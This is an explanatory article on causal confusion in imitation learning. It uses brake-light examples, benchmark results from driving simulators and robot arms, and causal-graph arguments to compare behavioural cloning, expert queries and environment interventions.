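# Expert queries and environment interventions in imitation learning: what recorded demonstrations cannot show

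## Learning from recorded demonstrations, and the difference between seeing and intervening

Imitation learning trains a machine to perform a task by copying an expert, which may be a person, a scripted controller or another trained program. "Learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" are other names for the same general framework (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). Its main advantage is efficiency, because the expert's recorded choices supply a right answer for each moment, whereas reinforcement learning, the usual alternative, finds good behaviour by trial and error, often over thousands or millions of steps. Its main difficulty is that a recording shows what the expert did but often not what the expert was responding to.

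*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known illustration, in which two neural networks with the same architecture learn to drive from the same recordings of a human driver. Model A receives a camera image that shows the windscreen and the dashboard. Model B receives the same image with the dashboard masked out. An indicator light on the dashboard comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Both models fit the recordings well, but only model B drives well on the road, even though model A receives more information. Model A has learned to brake when the light is on, although the light is an effect of braking and not its cause.

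The story is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also produced the same kind of failure in simulated control tasks and video games. *GABRIL* (2025), which proposes a remedy based on gaze, retells the story with a traffic light as the true cause of the braking.

### Behavioural cloning and the trouble with held-out error

A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, and an action $a$ is what the agent does there, such as turning the wheel or pressing the brake. A policy $\pi$ maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions, in which case $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. An episode is one attempt at the task, and the horizon $T$ is its number of steps. A rollout runs a policy through an episode, with the policy choosing an action in each state it reaches. A demonstration records an episode in which the expert acted, as a sequence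 $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \ldots$ of states and actions. Demonstrations are passive data when the learner had no influence on their contents.

Behavioural cloning is the simplest way to use such data. It breaks the demonstrations up into $M$ separate pairs of state and action, ignores their order, and treats the prediction of the action from the state as an ordinary problem of supervised learning. In the notation of *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), slightly simplified, the learner looks for parameters

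$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell\big(a_j, \pi_\theta(s_j)\big),$$

where the loss $\ell$ measures how far the policy's output is from the expert's action. For a continuous action such as a steering angle, $\ell$ is usually the squared distance between the two. For a choice among a few discrete actions it is usually $-\ln \pi_\theta(a_j \mid s_j)$, and minimising it amounts to choosing the parameters under which the expert's recorded actions are most probable.

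The standard way to test a supervised learner is to measure its loss on held-out data. This is reasonable for a program that labels photographs, because the label it gives one photograph does not affect which photograph comes next. A policy's actions, however, help determine the states it meets next. The held-out pairs come from the expert's driving, so the loss on them measures how well the policy predicts the expert's actions while the expert is driving.

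An invented example shows how wide the gap between held-out accuracy and driving performance can be. A driver brakes exactly when a pedestrian is ahead, and each 50 video frames of braking are followed by 950 frames of free driving. An indicator light in each frame shows whether the brake was down in the previous frame. A policy that brakes if and only if the light is on disagrees with the driver in two frames out of every thousand: the first frame of braking, when the light is still off, and the first frame after braking, when it is still on. Its held-out accuracy is 99.8%, but in the car it never brakes, because the light starts off and only braking can turn it on. A policy that watched for pedestrians and misjudged one frame in a hundred at random would have five times the held-out error but would be safer to ride with.

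The general name for this mismatch is covariate shift, a difference between the states in the training data and the states the learner meets when it acts. It can happen without a misleading dashboard light. A cloned driver who takes one bend a little wide ends up where the expert never drove, has no example of how to recover, and is likely to make another error. In the worst case, the total error grows faster than in proportion to the horizon. Features that carry traces of earlier actions make the problem worse. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, give the example of a car that should learn to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, so the learner learns to rely on it. Once it brakes by mistake, its next input includes that braking, which makes it more likely to keep braking.

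### Seeing the light on, and setting it on

A causal graph lets us state exactly what model A got wrong. It has a node for every variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. A variable's direct causes are called its parents. The brake-light example needs four variables: $z$ for the state and action a moment ago, $h$ for whether a pedestrian is ahead now, $l$ for the light in the current image, and $a$ for the driver's current action. Arrows run from $z$ to $h$, because a pedestrian who was there a moment ago is probably still there, and from $z$ to $l$, because the light records the last press of the pedal. An arrow also runs from $h$ to $a$, but none runs from $l$ to $a$. The light is therefore a nuisance variable, meaning a feature that is correlated with the expert's action but does not cause it.

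The light and the action are linked because $z$ influences both. A common cause like $z$ is called a confounder, or a hidden confounder if it is missing from the learner's data. De Haan and colleagues draw a graph with the same structure for imitation in general, in which the previous state and action influence every feature of the current state, and an unknown subset of those features influences the expert. The diagnosis is nearly the same in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), although the common cause there is the hazard on the road, which makes the expert brake and thereby lights the indicator.

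Two probabilities are easily confused in ordinary language. The conditional probability $p(a \mid l)$ describes how the driver acts when the light happens to be in position $l$. The interventional probability $p(a \mid do(l))$ describes how the driver would act if someone set the light to $l$. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) explains this "do-operator" with a lawn sprinkler. If a farmer looks only at the occasions when the sprinkler ran for ten minutes, that selection also carries information about the season, and therefore about the rain and how slippery it made the pavement. If the farmer turns the sprinkler on by hand, the season no longer influences the sprinkler. On the graph, an intervention removes the arrows that point into the variable being set and leaves all the others in place.

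The same operation on the brake light takes two lines. The graph implies that the joint distribution factorises, with one term for each variable given its parents:

$$p(z,h,l,a) = p(z)\,p(h \mid z)\,p(l \mid z)\,p(a \mid h).$$

Setting the light deletes the term $p(l \mid z)$. Comparing what one sees with what one would get by intervening gives

$$p(a \mid l) = \sum_{z,h} p(z \mid l)\,p(h \mid z)\,p(a \mid h), \qquad p(a \mid do(l)) = \sum_{z,h} p(z)\,p(h \mid z)\,p(a \mid h) = p(a).$$

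The expressions differ only in that one uses $p(z \mid l)$ and the other uses $p(z)$, so only the first treats the light as evidence about the recent past. With the invented numbers above, the driver is braking in 49 of the 50 frames where the light is on, so $p(\text{brake} \mid \text{light on})$ is 0.98. But $p(\text{brake} \mid do(\text{light on}))$ is 0.05, the share of all frames in which the driver brakes. If someone wired the indicator to a switch and flicked it at random, the light would not affect the driver's braking. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) draws the same contrast between a conditional probability close to one and an interventional probability equal to the overall frequency of braking.

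This matters for a policy that will act, because deploying it is a kind of intervention. Once the learner drives, the light no longer reflects the habits of a competent human, so it no longer provides whatever information it used to give about pedestrians. De Haan and colleagues model a shift in the states as an intervention on the state, and argue that a policy that reproduces $p(a \mid do(s))$, the expert's response to states that someone has set, will be robust to such shifts. *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) frames this as the question of how the expert's action would change if we were to set the current state. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* suggests using $p(a \mid do(s))$ as the training target for behavioural cloning instead of the ordinary conditional probability.

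The contrast above between seeing and setting the light concerns the light alone. If the learner's state contains both the pedestrian and the light, one can condition on both, and then $p(a \mid h, l)$ and $p(a \mid do(h, l))$ are equal for every combination that occurs in the data. Spencer and colleagues stress that cloning recovers the expert's policy when every relevant variable is observed, data are unlimited and all states are covered. In the invented example, the evidence consists of the two frames in a thousand where pedestrian and light disagree. Those frames are enough in principle, but a learner with limited data could easily miss them. If the light came on in the same frame in which the driver braked, there would be no such frames. Hidden confounders are a separate obstacle, since more recordings of the same kind may not remove them. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*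 (2026) shows that a cloned policy can match the expert's performance when there is no unobserved confounding, and gives a driving example in which it falls short when there is.

### Two ways out of passive data

If the learner cannot tell from the recordings what the expert responds to, it can show the expert a state and ask for the action, or it can act in the environment and see what happens. In the brake-light story, the expert query would be to show the driver a clear road with the light on and ask what they would do. The environment intervention would be to let model A and model B each drive for a while and compare the results.

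An expert query requires an expert who is still available after the demonstrations and can give a sensible answer about a state they did not choose. This is easy for a planning program but can be hard for people. Spencer and colleagues call live queries impractical in many settings because the human has to make quick control decisions that don't take effect. De Haan and colleagues note that it may not be possible to put a human driver in the dangerous situations that a half-trained learner gets into.

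A learner that acts in the environment does not have to query the expert, but it needs somewhere safe to act. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, point out that every real attempt by a robot takes time, equipment and energy, and often human effort to supervise it and reset the scene. They add that a failure may damage something or leave the robot unable to continue. A simulator avoids most of these problems if it resembles the world closely enough.

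The learner may also need a signal of whether it did well. *Modeling Human Driving Behavior through Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) argues that interaction during training requires an explicit or implicit reward function, since the agent may reach states that the demonstrations don't cover. How much of a signal the learner needs depends on the method. De Haan and colleagues use only the total reward of each completed episode. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator and the stored demonstrations without any rewards, provided the expert visited every state the learner will visit.

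### Knowing the causes and matching the performance

The learner can have two goals, which are easy to confuse in the brake-light example because the policy that watches the pedestrian both responds to what the driver responds to and drives well. One goal is to know the causes of the expert's behaviour, which means being able to say how the expert would act if someone set a given feature of the state. De Haan and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, a model that correctly predicts the expert's action under every such intervention must contain the right causal graph. The other goal is to match the expert's performance. If $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of an episode under policy $\pi$, the aim is to keep $J(\pi)$ no higher than the expert's cost, however the policy does so.

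A learner can match an expert's performance without identifying what causes the expert's actions, or the reverse. Suppose a driver stops for pedestrians at a crossing where the signal always turns red as someone steps out. A policy that relies on the signal will drive just as well as long as the red signal and the pedestrians appear together, even though the signal is not why the driver stops. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) considers the opposite case, using motorway footage filmed from a drone. The footage does not show the tail light of the car in front, which the human driver uses. An engineer may know that the tail light matters, but the imitator still cannot observe it. The paper therefore aims to match the expert's performance. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* notes that when the expert and imitator observe different things, equal returns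 may require a policy quite unlike the expert's.

Finding out what the expert wants is separate from both of these goals. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish learning how an expert acts from learning why, meaning what reward the expert is pursuing. A separate branch, called inverse reinforcement learning, studies that question. The causes in the brake-light story are instead features of the situation, such as a pedestrian or a light.

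Querying the expert about a chosen state gives direct evidence of how well we understand what causes the expert's actions, while running a policy in the environment and observing the return gives direct evidence of how well that policy performs. We can use returns to infer what causes the expert's actions only if we also assume that the best-performing policy relies on the same features as the expert.

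## Causal confusion: the evidence and the dispute over its cause

A cloned policy suffers from causal confusion when it fails because it relies on nuisance variables, such as the brake light, instead of on what made the expert act. The term comes from the title of the paper by de Haan and colleagues, though the text mostly calls it "causal misidentification". They also describe a symptom in which the learner behaves worse when given more information. An engineer can look for this without knowing what the expert responds to.

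Extra inputs can make any supervised learner overfit more, but ordinary overfitting raises the error on held-out data. In causal confusion, the held-out error stays low or even falls while the learner performs worse in the environment.

### The benchmark experiments

To study the symptom, de Haan and colleagues deliberately produced it in five simulated tasks. In MountainCar an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, in Hopper a one-legged robot has to hop forwards, and the other three tasks are the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. The experts were programs trained on the tasks by reinforcement learning. For each task the researchers trained two policies with the same network architecture on the same demonstrations, but gave only one of them the previous action as an extra input. In MountainCar and Hopper the previous action was an extra, unlabelled number in the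 state vector, and the comparison policy received random noise in its place. In the Atari games it was a small symbol on the screen, and the comparison policy saw the ordinary frames.

A policy that relies on the extra input tends to repeat its last action, whether or not that action was right. In the yellow-light example, the car brakes by mistake and then keeps braking. This repetition is called latching.

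Every policy reached a validation error close to zero. Policies without the extra input earned rewards that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while those with it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the policy given the symbol had the lower loss on held-out demonstrations but earned the lower reward in play.

The experimenters added the nuisance variable themselves, so these results show little about how often the problem arises on its own. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) makes this criticism and studies a more natural case, in which the policy receives several recent observations, can work out its previous action from them, and repeats it. The paper calls this the copycat problem.

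### Driving simulators

For evidence of causal confusion in an experiment not designed to produce it, de Haan and colleagues cited an existing driving study. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V on 2.5 million frames of driving by the game's navigation system. They disturbed this expert with random noise every 30 seconds so that the recordings would include recoveries. The policies received the view from the car and an overhead plan of nearby vehicles and pedestrians, which in some versions also showed the car's recent path. The plan had either the direction of travel or north at the top. Each policy then drove ten times in each of eight places that were not in the training data.

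| Plan view | Recent path shown | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of travel at top | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Direction of travel at top | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| North at top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |
| North at top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |

"Perplexity" means the average negative log-probability that the policy gave to the expert's action on held-out data, so lower is better. An intervention means that the game's AI took over after the car had been stuck for 30 seconds. With the path in view, the policies predicted the expert better, but they drove only about half as far between interventions and collided at least about twice as often.

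De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows and call them strong evidence. The collision counts vary a good deal (6.49 ± 5.72 against 3.38 ± 2.55), although the averages differ in the same direction in both views. Another comparison in the same study makes the result more convincing. When the plan showed a coarse road map instead of the path, driving also got worse, but perplexity got slightly worse too, as expected from an input that just makes the problem harder to learn. Only the path improved prediction and harmed driving. Wang and colleagues attribute this to behavioural cloning's tendency to overfit to the expert's data.

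A related failure appeared in the CARLA driving simulator without any unusual input. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) gave their policies one camera image, the car's speed and a navigation command such as "take the next left". In the recordings, a stationary car nearly always stays stationary, for instance at a red light. The policies learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and had trouble starting again. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem. They attributed a failed episode to it if the car had stood still with no throttle for at least eight seconds before time ran out.

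The share of such episodes rose with the amount of training data, which ranged from 2 to 100 hours of driving. In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best success rate. As a partial remedy, the team also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, so that it would learn visual signs of whether the car should be moving. Some cars still got stuck, but in a new town with new weather the change raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. In regular traffic, the rate rose only from 54% to 56%.

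The inertia problem resembles the brake-light example less than it seems to. The expert program held a steady 35 km/h on straight roads, so it presumably responded to the car's current speed. Codevilla and colleagues also note that a policy without this input could not learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a given speed. The policy seems to give too much weight to a real cause of the expert's actions, and masking the speedometer would not fix that.

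### The objection that nothing is confounded

Spencer and colleagues accept that policies fail in this way, but they dispute that the failures have to do with causality.

1. De Haan and colleagues identify the previous state and action as the confounder of the current state and the expert's action. In their experiments, however, both are observed variables.
2. Confounding requires that $p(a \mid do(s))$ differ from $p(a \mid s)$. When every variable is observed, the two are equal wherever the data has support, meaning for every state that has some chance of appearing in the demonstrations.
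3. Given unlimited data, full support and a class of policies that contains the expert's, behavioural cloning therefore recovers the expert's policy.
4. If cloning fails in such a setting, then either the data were insufficient or the model was misspecified, that is, unable to represent the expert's policy. The learner comes to rely on features that predict the expert's actions well but also carry its own mistakes back into its input, and covariate shift follows.

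The equality in step 2 is easy to check. Let $x$ stand for all the features of the current state, $x_C$ for those the expert responds to, and $z$ for the previous state and action. In the graph that de Haan and colleagues draw, $z$ influences $a$ only through $x$, so

$$p(a \mid x) = \frac{\sum_z p(z)\,p(x \mid z)\,p(a \mid x_C)}{\sum_z p(z)\,p(x \mid z)} = p(a \mid x_C) = p(a \mid do(x)).$$

The denominator is $p(x)$, so the fraction is defined only if $p(x)$ is greater than zero, which is the support condition. The calculation also shows that step 1 is stronger than the argument needs, because the term $p(a \mid x_C)$ comes out of the sum whether or not anyone recorded $z$. The argument does need $z$ to have no effect on the expert's action except through $x$. If $z$ affects the action in another way, for example because the expert keeps braking out of habit, the learner needs $z$ as an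 input too.

The argument is sound, so "confounder" is a misleading word for the previous action in these benchmarks. Its practical significance depends on the conditions in step 3, because a strongly predictive nuisance variable disagrees with the real causes in little of the data.

Spencer and colleagues also tested plain cloning, using 25 demonstrations per task and seven random seeds. It came close to the expert on most of the standard benchmarks. In MountainCar, where de Haan and colleagues had reported a failure, the average return was −107.8 without the previous action and −105.4 with it, against −99.6 for the expert. Spencer and colleagues say stronger optimisation and a different choice of model were enough to get reasonable results where earlier papers had found cloning weak.

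This does not fully refute the earlier results. The comparison with and without the previous action leaves out Hopper and all the Atari games. In two simulated walking tasks, average return was lower when the previous action was included, at 4,451 rather than 5,349 for the two-legged Walker2d and 2,919 rather than 3,353 for the four-legged Ant. The returns vary enough that either drop could be due to chance.

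They concede de Haan and colleagues' point that cloning will perform poorly, even with unlimited data, if an unobserved variable confounds the state and the expert's action.

### Three failures with the same symptom

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish between an observed nuisance variable, a model too weak to fit the expert, and a hidden confounder. The hypothetical driver from the brake-light example, who brakes for 50 frames and then drives freely for 950, can illustrate all three.

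If the learner sees both the pedestrian and the light, and its network can represent the driver's rule exactly, the light is an observed nuisance variable. The two frames in a thousand where the light disagrees with the pedestrian are then enough to show that the driver's rule doesn't depend on the light. More recordings will help, and so will removing the light.

Now suppose that the network is too weak to recognise pedestrians reliably and must follow either its pedestrian detector or the light. Following the detector gives the wrong action in 1% of frames and following the light in 0.2%, so cloning produces a policy that follows the light, and more recordings only make that result more certain. The stuck cars in CARLA, which became more common with more data, look more like this than like a shortage of data. Codevilla and colleagues' explanation, that the additional hours mostly repeated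 common behaviour, is compatible with this. If the network is too weak, a larger one would help, and so would removing the light, which would force the policy to use its detector.

The last possibility is that the driver can see the pedestrian but the camera cannot. The pedestrian is a hidden confounder, because their presence determines both when the driver brakes and how much harm a failure to brake would do. The learner can estimate perfectly from the recordings that the driver brakes in 49 out of 50 frames when the light is on and in 1 out of 950 when it is off. A policy that draws its actions with exactly these probabilities brakes in 5% of all frames, as the driver does, and in bursts that last 50 frames on average. But the bursts begin at random moments, unrelated to pedestrians. More data or a larger network would not help, because there is no estimation error left to remove. Without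 the light, the policy would still brake at random in 5% of frames.

*On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) makes the same distinction between observed nuisance variables and hidden confounders, and measures the effect of hidden confounders in a simulated recommender system. An expert with access to the full context provided 100 episodes of demonstrations. An imitator without that access still achieved the optimal score when the hidden context had the same distribution in testing as in the demonstrations. Its score fell as the two distributions diverged.

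MountainCar and Hopper give the learner the complete state, so Spencer and colleagues' objection fully applies to them. The driving studies are harder to classify. In CARLA, the expert had a map and the exact positions of all vehicles and pedestrians, while the learner had a single image. The navigation system in Grand Theft Auto presumably read the state of the game rather than the image on the screen. Hidden confounders may therefore have contributed to both results, but neither study was designed to test this.

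When the nuisance variable is observed, the two accounts make nearly the same predictions: low held-out error, poor behaviour, and improvement once the learner has enough data in which the nuisance variable and the real cause vary separately. But they recommend different remedies. De Haan and colleagues use interventions to find out which features to keep. Spencer and colleagues recommend a more capable model where that is enough, and otherwise a simulator that shows which states the learner reaches, so that training can concentrate on similar states in the demonstrations.

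The choice of remedy matters most when there is a hidden confounder. Spencer and colleagues suggest measuring and correcting the resulting covariate shift in that case too. But as *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) points out, such corrections change the states on which the learner is trained or tested, not the probability of the expert's action given what the imitator observes. If the camera cannot see the pedestrian, the problem lies in that probability. Choosing among the recorded features would not help either, because none of them shows the pedestrian.

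### Robot arms and irrelevant visual cues

More recent evidence comes from robot arms that learn from camera images. *What Matters, When?* (Chavan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a widely used imitation method that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time. In two simulated tasks, the arm had to pick up an object and put it in a container, and in the harder task the container's position varied as well. The policies learned from 100 scripted demonstrations per task, all in uncluttered scenes, and succeeded in 98.5% and 99.7% of runs in similar scenes. The researchers then added objects and containers that resembled the correct ones in colour or shape.

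Measuring each stage separately distinguished a loss of skill from a wrong choice of target. In the harder task, with three extra objects of the target's colour, the arm picked up the right object in only 39.2% of runs. When it did, it lifted the object 93.8% of the time, and after a successful lift it placed the object correctly 95.5% of the time. With two extra containers of the right shape, picking was almost unaffected at 97.5%, but correct placement after a successful lift fell to 33.9%. The policy could still carry out the movements, but it chose objects largely by colour and containers largely by shape. With look-alikes of every kind present, overall success was 39.5% in the easier task and 14.0% in the harder one. On a real arm, the same method succeeded in 33 of 40 runs in clean scenes and in none of 40 with look-alikes.

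These failures support one half of Spencer and colleagues' account. The demonstrations contained no scenes in which colour or shape was misleading, so the data had no support there. When Chavan and colleagues pasted artificial look-alikes into the training images, success rose to 100% in the easier task and 64% in the harder one. However, feedback did not cause the shift, because the experimenters changed the scene before the robot acted. Chavan and colleagues acknowledge that the preference for colour over shape may be peculiar to the objects they used.

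*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) suggests why a network might depend on such a cue. It divides an observation into a causal feature $u$, such as an object's shape and position, and a shortcut feature $v$, such as a background texture that always accompanies the object in the training data. In an ideal policy, the action $a$ depends only on $u$, so $P(a \mid u, v) = P(a \mid u)$. But a network may come to depend on $v$ if $v$ is easier to learn, even when $u$ is the better predictor. *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) describes policies that target the largest or most distinctive object in view, and *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (2026) describes policies that carry out whichever task was paired with the current camera angle during training. In *Deployment-Time Reliability of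 Learned Robot Policies* (2026), the misleading cue is a background colour that usually accompanied one way of pulling a book from a shelf.

*Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) gives the clearest example of the original symptom, in which less information produces better behaviour. Proprioceptive input is the robot's own reading of its position, and most policies receive it alongside the camera images. In tests on real robots, policies without it averaged 85% success when the height of the set-up changed, against 0% for policies with it. For horizontal changes, the figures were 64% and 6%. According to the paper, the position readings let a policy replay the training trajectories. The method also needs cameras that show everything relevant to the task, which here took two wide-angle cameras on the wrists. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) warns that permanently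 discarding an input can remove information that other tasks need.

Past observations also remain a problem, but not always for the reason the early experiments suggested. According to *BPP* (2026), adding them often lowers performance, and most high-performing robot policies use only the current observation. The paper argues that copying past actions is only one cause, because a long sequence contains many other irrelevant patterns that a policy can learn. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) compared how strongly actions depend on earlier actions in a policy's rollouts and in the expert's demonstrations. A policy that copies its past actions too much should show a stronger dependence than the expert. Modern diffusion policies, which generate an action by gradually removing noise from a random one, showed a much weaker dependence, so they used their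 past actions too little. *Online Adaptation to Latent Physical Properties for Learning from Demonstration* (2026) summarises the finding of *BPP* as a coverage problem, meaning that the demonstrations contain too few of the histories a policy may encounter. More demonstrations will not necessarily fix this, because, as *When Listening Becomes Easier* notes of robot policies in general, additional data reduces reliance on irrelevant patterns only when it adds the relevant variation.

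## When demonstrations alone cannot identify the causes of the expert's actions

If the possible causes of the expert's actions always vary together in the demonstrations, two causal models can generate exactly the same demonstrations but predict different actions when someone sets a feature of the state. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind, together with the stated assumptions, would determine it uniquely. Here the quantity is $p(a \mid do(s))$, the expert's response to a state that someone has set, and the data are recordings of the expert at work.

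### A hundred steps of driving

Let $H$ be 1 when a hazard is on the road, and let $L$ be 1 when a dashboard light is on. The light shows whether the brake was down in the previous step. In an invented recording of 100 steps, a driver meets one hazard that lasts 50 steps and brakes exactly while it lasts. The table lists the four situations in the recording and the actions that four simple rules produce in them.

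| Hazard | Light | Steps | Driver | Brake if $H$ | Brake if $L$ | Brake if both | Brake if either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 49 | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Off | Off | 49 | No | No | No | No | No |
| On | Off | 1 | Brake | Brake | No | No | Brake |
| Off | On | 1 | No | No | Brake | No | Brake |

"Brake if $L$" disagrees with the driver in 2% of the steps, and "brake if both" and "brake if either" disagree in 1% each. All three fail in the car. "Brake if $L$" never brakes, like the light-following policy in the earlier example, and neither does "brake if both". "Brake if either" brakes for the first hazard and then never releases the brake, because its own braking keeps the light on.

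Only the two rare steps count against these rules. Suppose the driver slips, and does the opposite of what they intended, in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all steps. A step on which "brake if $H$" and "brake if $L$" agree has the same probability under both rules, so it drops out of the comparison. If the rules disagree on $k$ steps and the driver follows $H$ on all of them, the likelihood ratio in favour of $H$ is

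$$\left(\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)^{k}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $k = 2$, the recording favours $H$ by 361 to 1, and the other 98 steps do not affect this ratio.

Now delete the two rare steps, as would happen if the camera took each picture just after the pedal moved, so that the light and the pedal always matched. Then $k = 0$ and the ratio is 1, whether the recording has 98 steps or 98 million. All four rules fit it perfectly. So do two quite different causal models, in both of which $H$ is a fair coin flip and $A = 1$ means that the driver brakes:

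- In the brake-indicator model, $A = H$ and $L = A$. The driver watches the road, and the pedal switches the light on.
- In the warning-lamp model, $L = H$ and $A = L$. A sensor switches the light on when it detects a hazard, and the driver watches only the light.

In recordings from both models, half the time there is a hazard, the light is on and the driver brakes, and the other half there is no hazard, the light is off and the driver doesn't brake. If someone forces the light on whether or not there is a hazard, the driver brakes half the time in the first model and always in the second. If there is a hazard and someone holds the light off, the driver brakes in the first model but not in the second.

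A mechanic who knows how the dashboard works could rule out the second model, but that knowledge doesn't come from the recordings. Kaddour and colleagues point out more generally that data can support a particular factorisation of the joint distribution without showing that it will still hold when someone intervenes on a variable.

A preference for simple explanations doesn't identify the causes either. De Haan and colleagues tried a Bayesian method that spreads probability over all $2^n$ subsets of $n$ features and favours small subsets. This preference would count against "brake if both" and "brake if either", which use two features, but it can't choose between "brake if $H$" and "brake if $L$", which use one each. Starting interventions from the method's output helped early on in MountainCar and made little difference in Hopper.

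### Testing for causes in passive data

Causal discovery is the attempt to recover a causal graph from data. One of the best-known methods, the PC algorithm, tests which variables are independent once others are known, and keeps the graphs that match the results. In the graph that de Haan and colleagues draw for imitation, with $z$ again standing for the previous state and action, the test for a single feature $x_i$ is easy to state: there is an arrow from $x_i$ to the action $a$ if and only if $x_i$ still carries information about $a$ once $z$ is known. The amount of that information, in bits, is the conditional mutual information

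$$I(x_i; a \mid z) = \operatorname{Ent}(x_i \mid z) - \operatorname{Ent}(x_i \mid z, a),$$

where $\operatorname{Ent}$ is the entropy, or remaining uncertainty.

Inferring "no arrow" from "no information" requires an assumption called faithfulness. Under this assumption, every conditional independence in the data follows from the structure of the graph rather than merely from the particular functions that connect the variables.

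The test works on the original driving example, with its two rare steps. If the 100 steps are typical of a long recording in which hazards begin and end at random, each with a probability of 1 in 50 per step, the hazard alone carries 1 bit of information about the action, and the light alone carries 0.86 bits. Once the previous step is known, the light adds no information, because the previous step already determines it. The hazard still adds 0.14 bits, because it has sometimes changed since then. The test therefore keeps the arrow from $H$ and drops the one from $L$.

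Those 0.14 bits depend on the hazard being unpredictable. If the previous state and action determine $x_i$ exactly, no uncertainty about $x_i$ remains once $z$ is known, so both entropies are zero. The mutual information is then also zero, whether or not the expert responds to $x_i$. An algorithm that assumes faithfulness will therefore omit the arrow.

MountainCar has this property, because fixed equations give the car's next position and velocity from the last position, velocity and action. De Haan and colleagues estimated the information in each feature of the version that includes the previous action:

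| Feature | Information about the expert's action (bits) | The same, given the past (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| First original feature (a cause) | 0.377 | 0.013 |
| Second original feature (a cause) | 0.707 | 0.019 |
| Previous action (a nuisance variable) | 0.654 | 0.027 |

Before conditioning on the past, the previous action looks more informative than one of the true causes. After conditioning, all three features carry almost no information, so by this test the expert responds to none of them. The small remaining values are probably estimation error. The previous action has the highest estimate in the last column, although its true value there must be zero because it is part of $z$.

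Features that never change within an episode are an extreme case. De Haan and colleagues mention tasks in which the expert's goal stays in the state throughout. If someone tells a robot's operator to fetch the red cup, the instruction at one step always determines the instruction at the next. The test would then indicate that the instruction has no influence on the operator's actions.

They conclude that passive causal discovery is inapplicable in such environments and that the learner must intervene. Their argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Their test conditions on the past, but their graph also allows a test that conditions on the rest of the current state. In that graph, only current features influence the action, so a nuisance variable adds no information about the action once all the other features are known, while a cause normally does. In the 100 steps of driving, the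 hazard adds 0.14 bits when the light is known, and the light adds nothing when the hazard is known. This difference remains even if the past determines both the hazard and the light.

This alternative test requires the feature to vary while the others stay the same, which amounts to the support condition in Spencer and colleagues' objection. Deterministic dynamics can make such variation rare or eliminate it. Suppose a timer that the driver can see turns the hazard on and off. The timer and the hazard always agree in the recordings, so each adds nothing once the other is known, and neither test can show which one the driver watches. In MountainCar, an expert with a fixed rule will probably seldom reach the same position and velocity after different actions, so there is likely to be little evidence for ruling out the previous action as a cause.

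### What complete interventions would settle

De Haan and colleagues back their case for interventions with a proposition about a learner that knows the expert's response to every state someone could set. It uses functional causal models, each of which consists of a graph and a function for every variable that computes it from its parents and some random noise. The models under consideration all share the graph described above and differ only in which features have arrows to the action. Let $G^*$ be the expert's graph and $\hat{G}$ the learner's. The proposition is that if the learner's model is faithful, and

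$$p^*(a \mid do(x)) = \hat{p}(a \mid do(x)) \quad \text{for every state } x \text{ and action } a,$$

then $\hat{G} = G^*$. The proof is short, and goes roughly as follows.

1. Setting all the features of the state removes every arrow that points into them. The only remaining link between a feature $x_i$ and the action is a direct arrow from $x_i$ to $a$, if there is one.
2. If a graph has no such arrow, changing $x_i$ while holding the other features fixed never changes $p(a \mid do(x))$.
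3. If changing $x_i$ in this way never changes $p(a \mid do(x))$, faithfulness implies that the graph has no such arrow.
4. The two models agree on $p(a \mid do(x))$ everywhere, so they agree on which features make a difference. They therefore have the same arrows.

Step 3 has to hold for both models, although the proposition mentions only the learner's. Otherwise the expert's graph could contain an arrow that never affects the action, and a faithful learner would leave it out.

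The proposition assumes faithfulness, but the case against passive discovery was that deterministic transitions violate faithfulness. Taken literally, the two arguments conflict. A model of MountainCar with the correct graph and dynamics is not faithful, so the proposition doesn't apply to it, even though MountainCar is the kind of environment for which the paper recommends interventions.

But the proof requires much less than full faithfulness. The problematic independence arises because $z$ determines $x_i$, which is no longer true once someone sets $x_i$ by hand. Step 3 requires only that every feature with an arrow to the action changes the expert's response in at least one state. This condition does not depend on whether the transitions are deterministic. The proposition therefore holds under a weaker premise, and the conflict is only in the wording.

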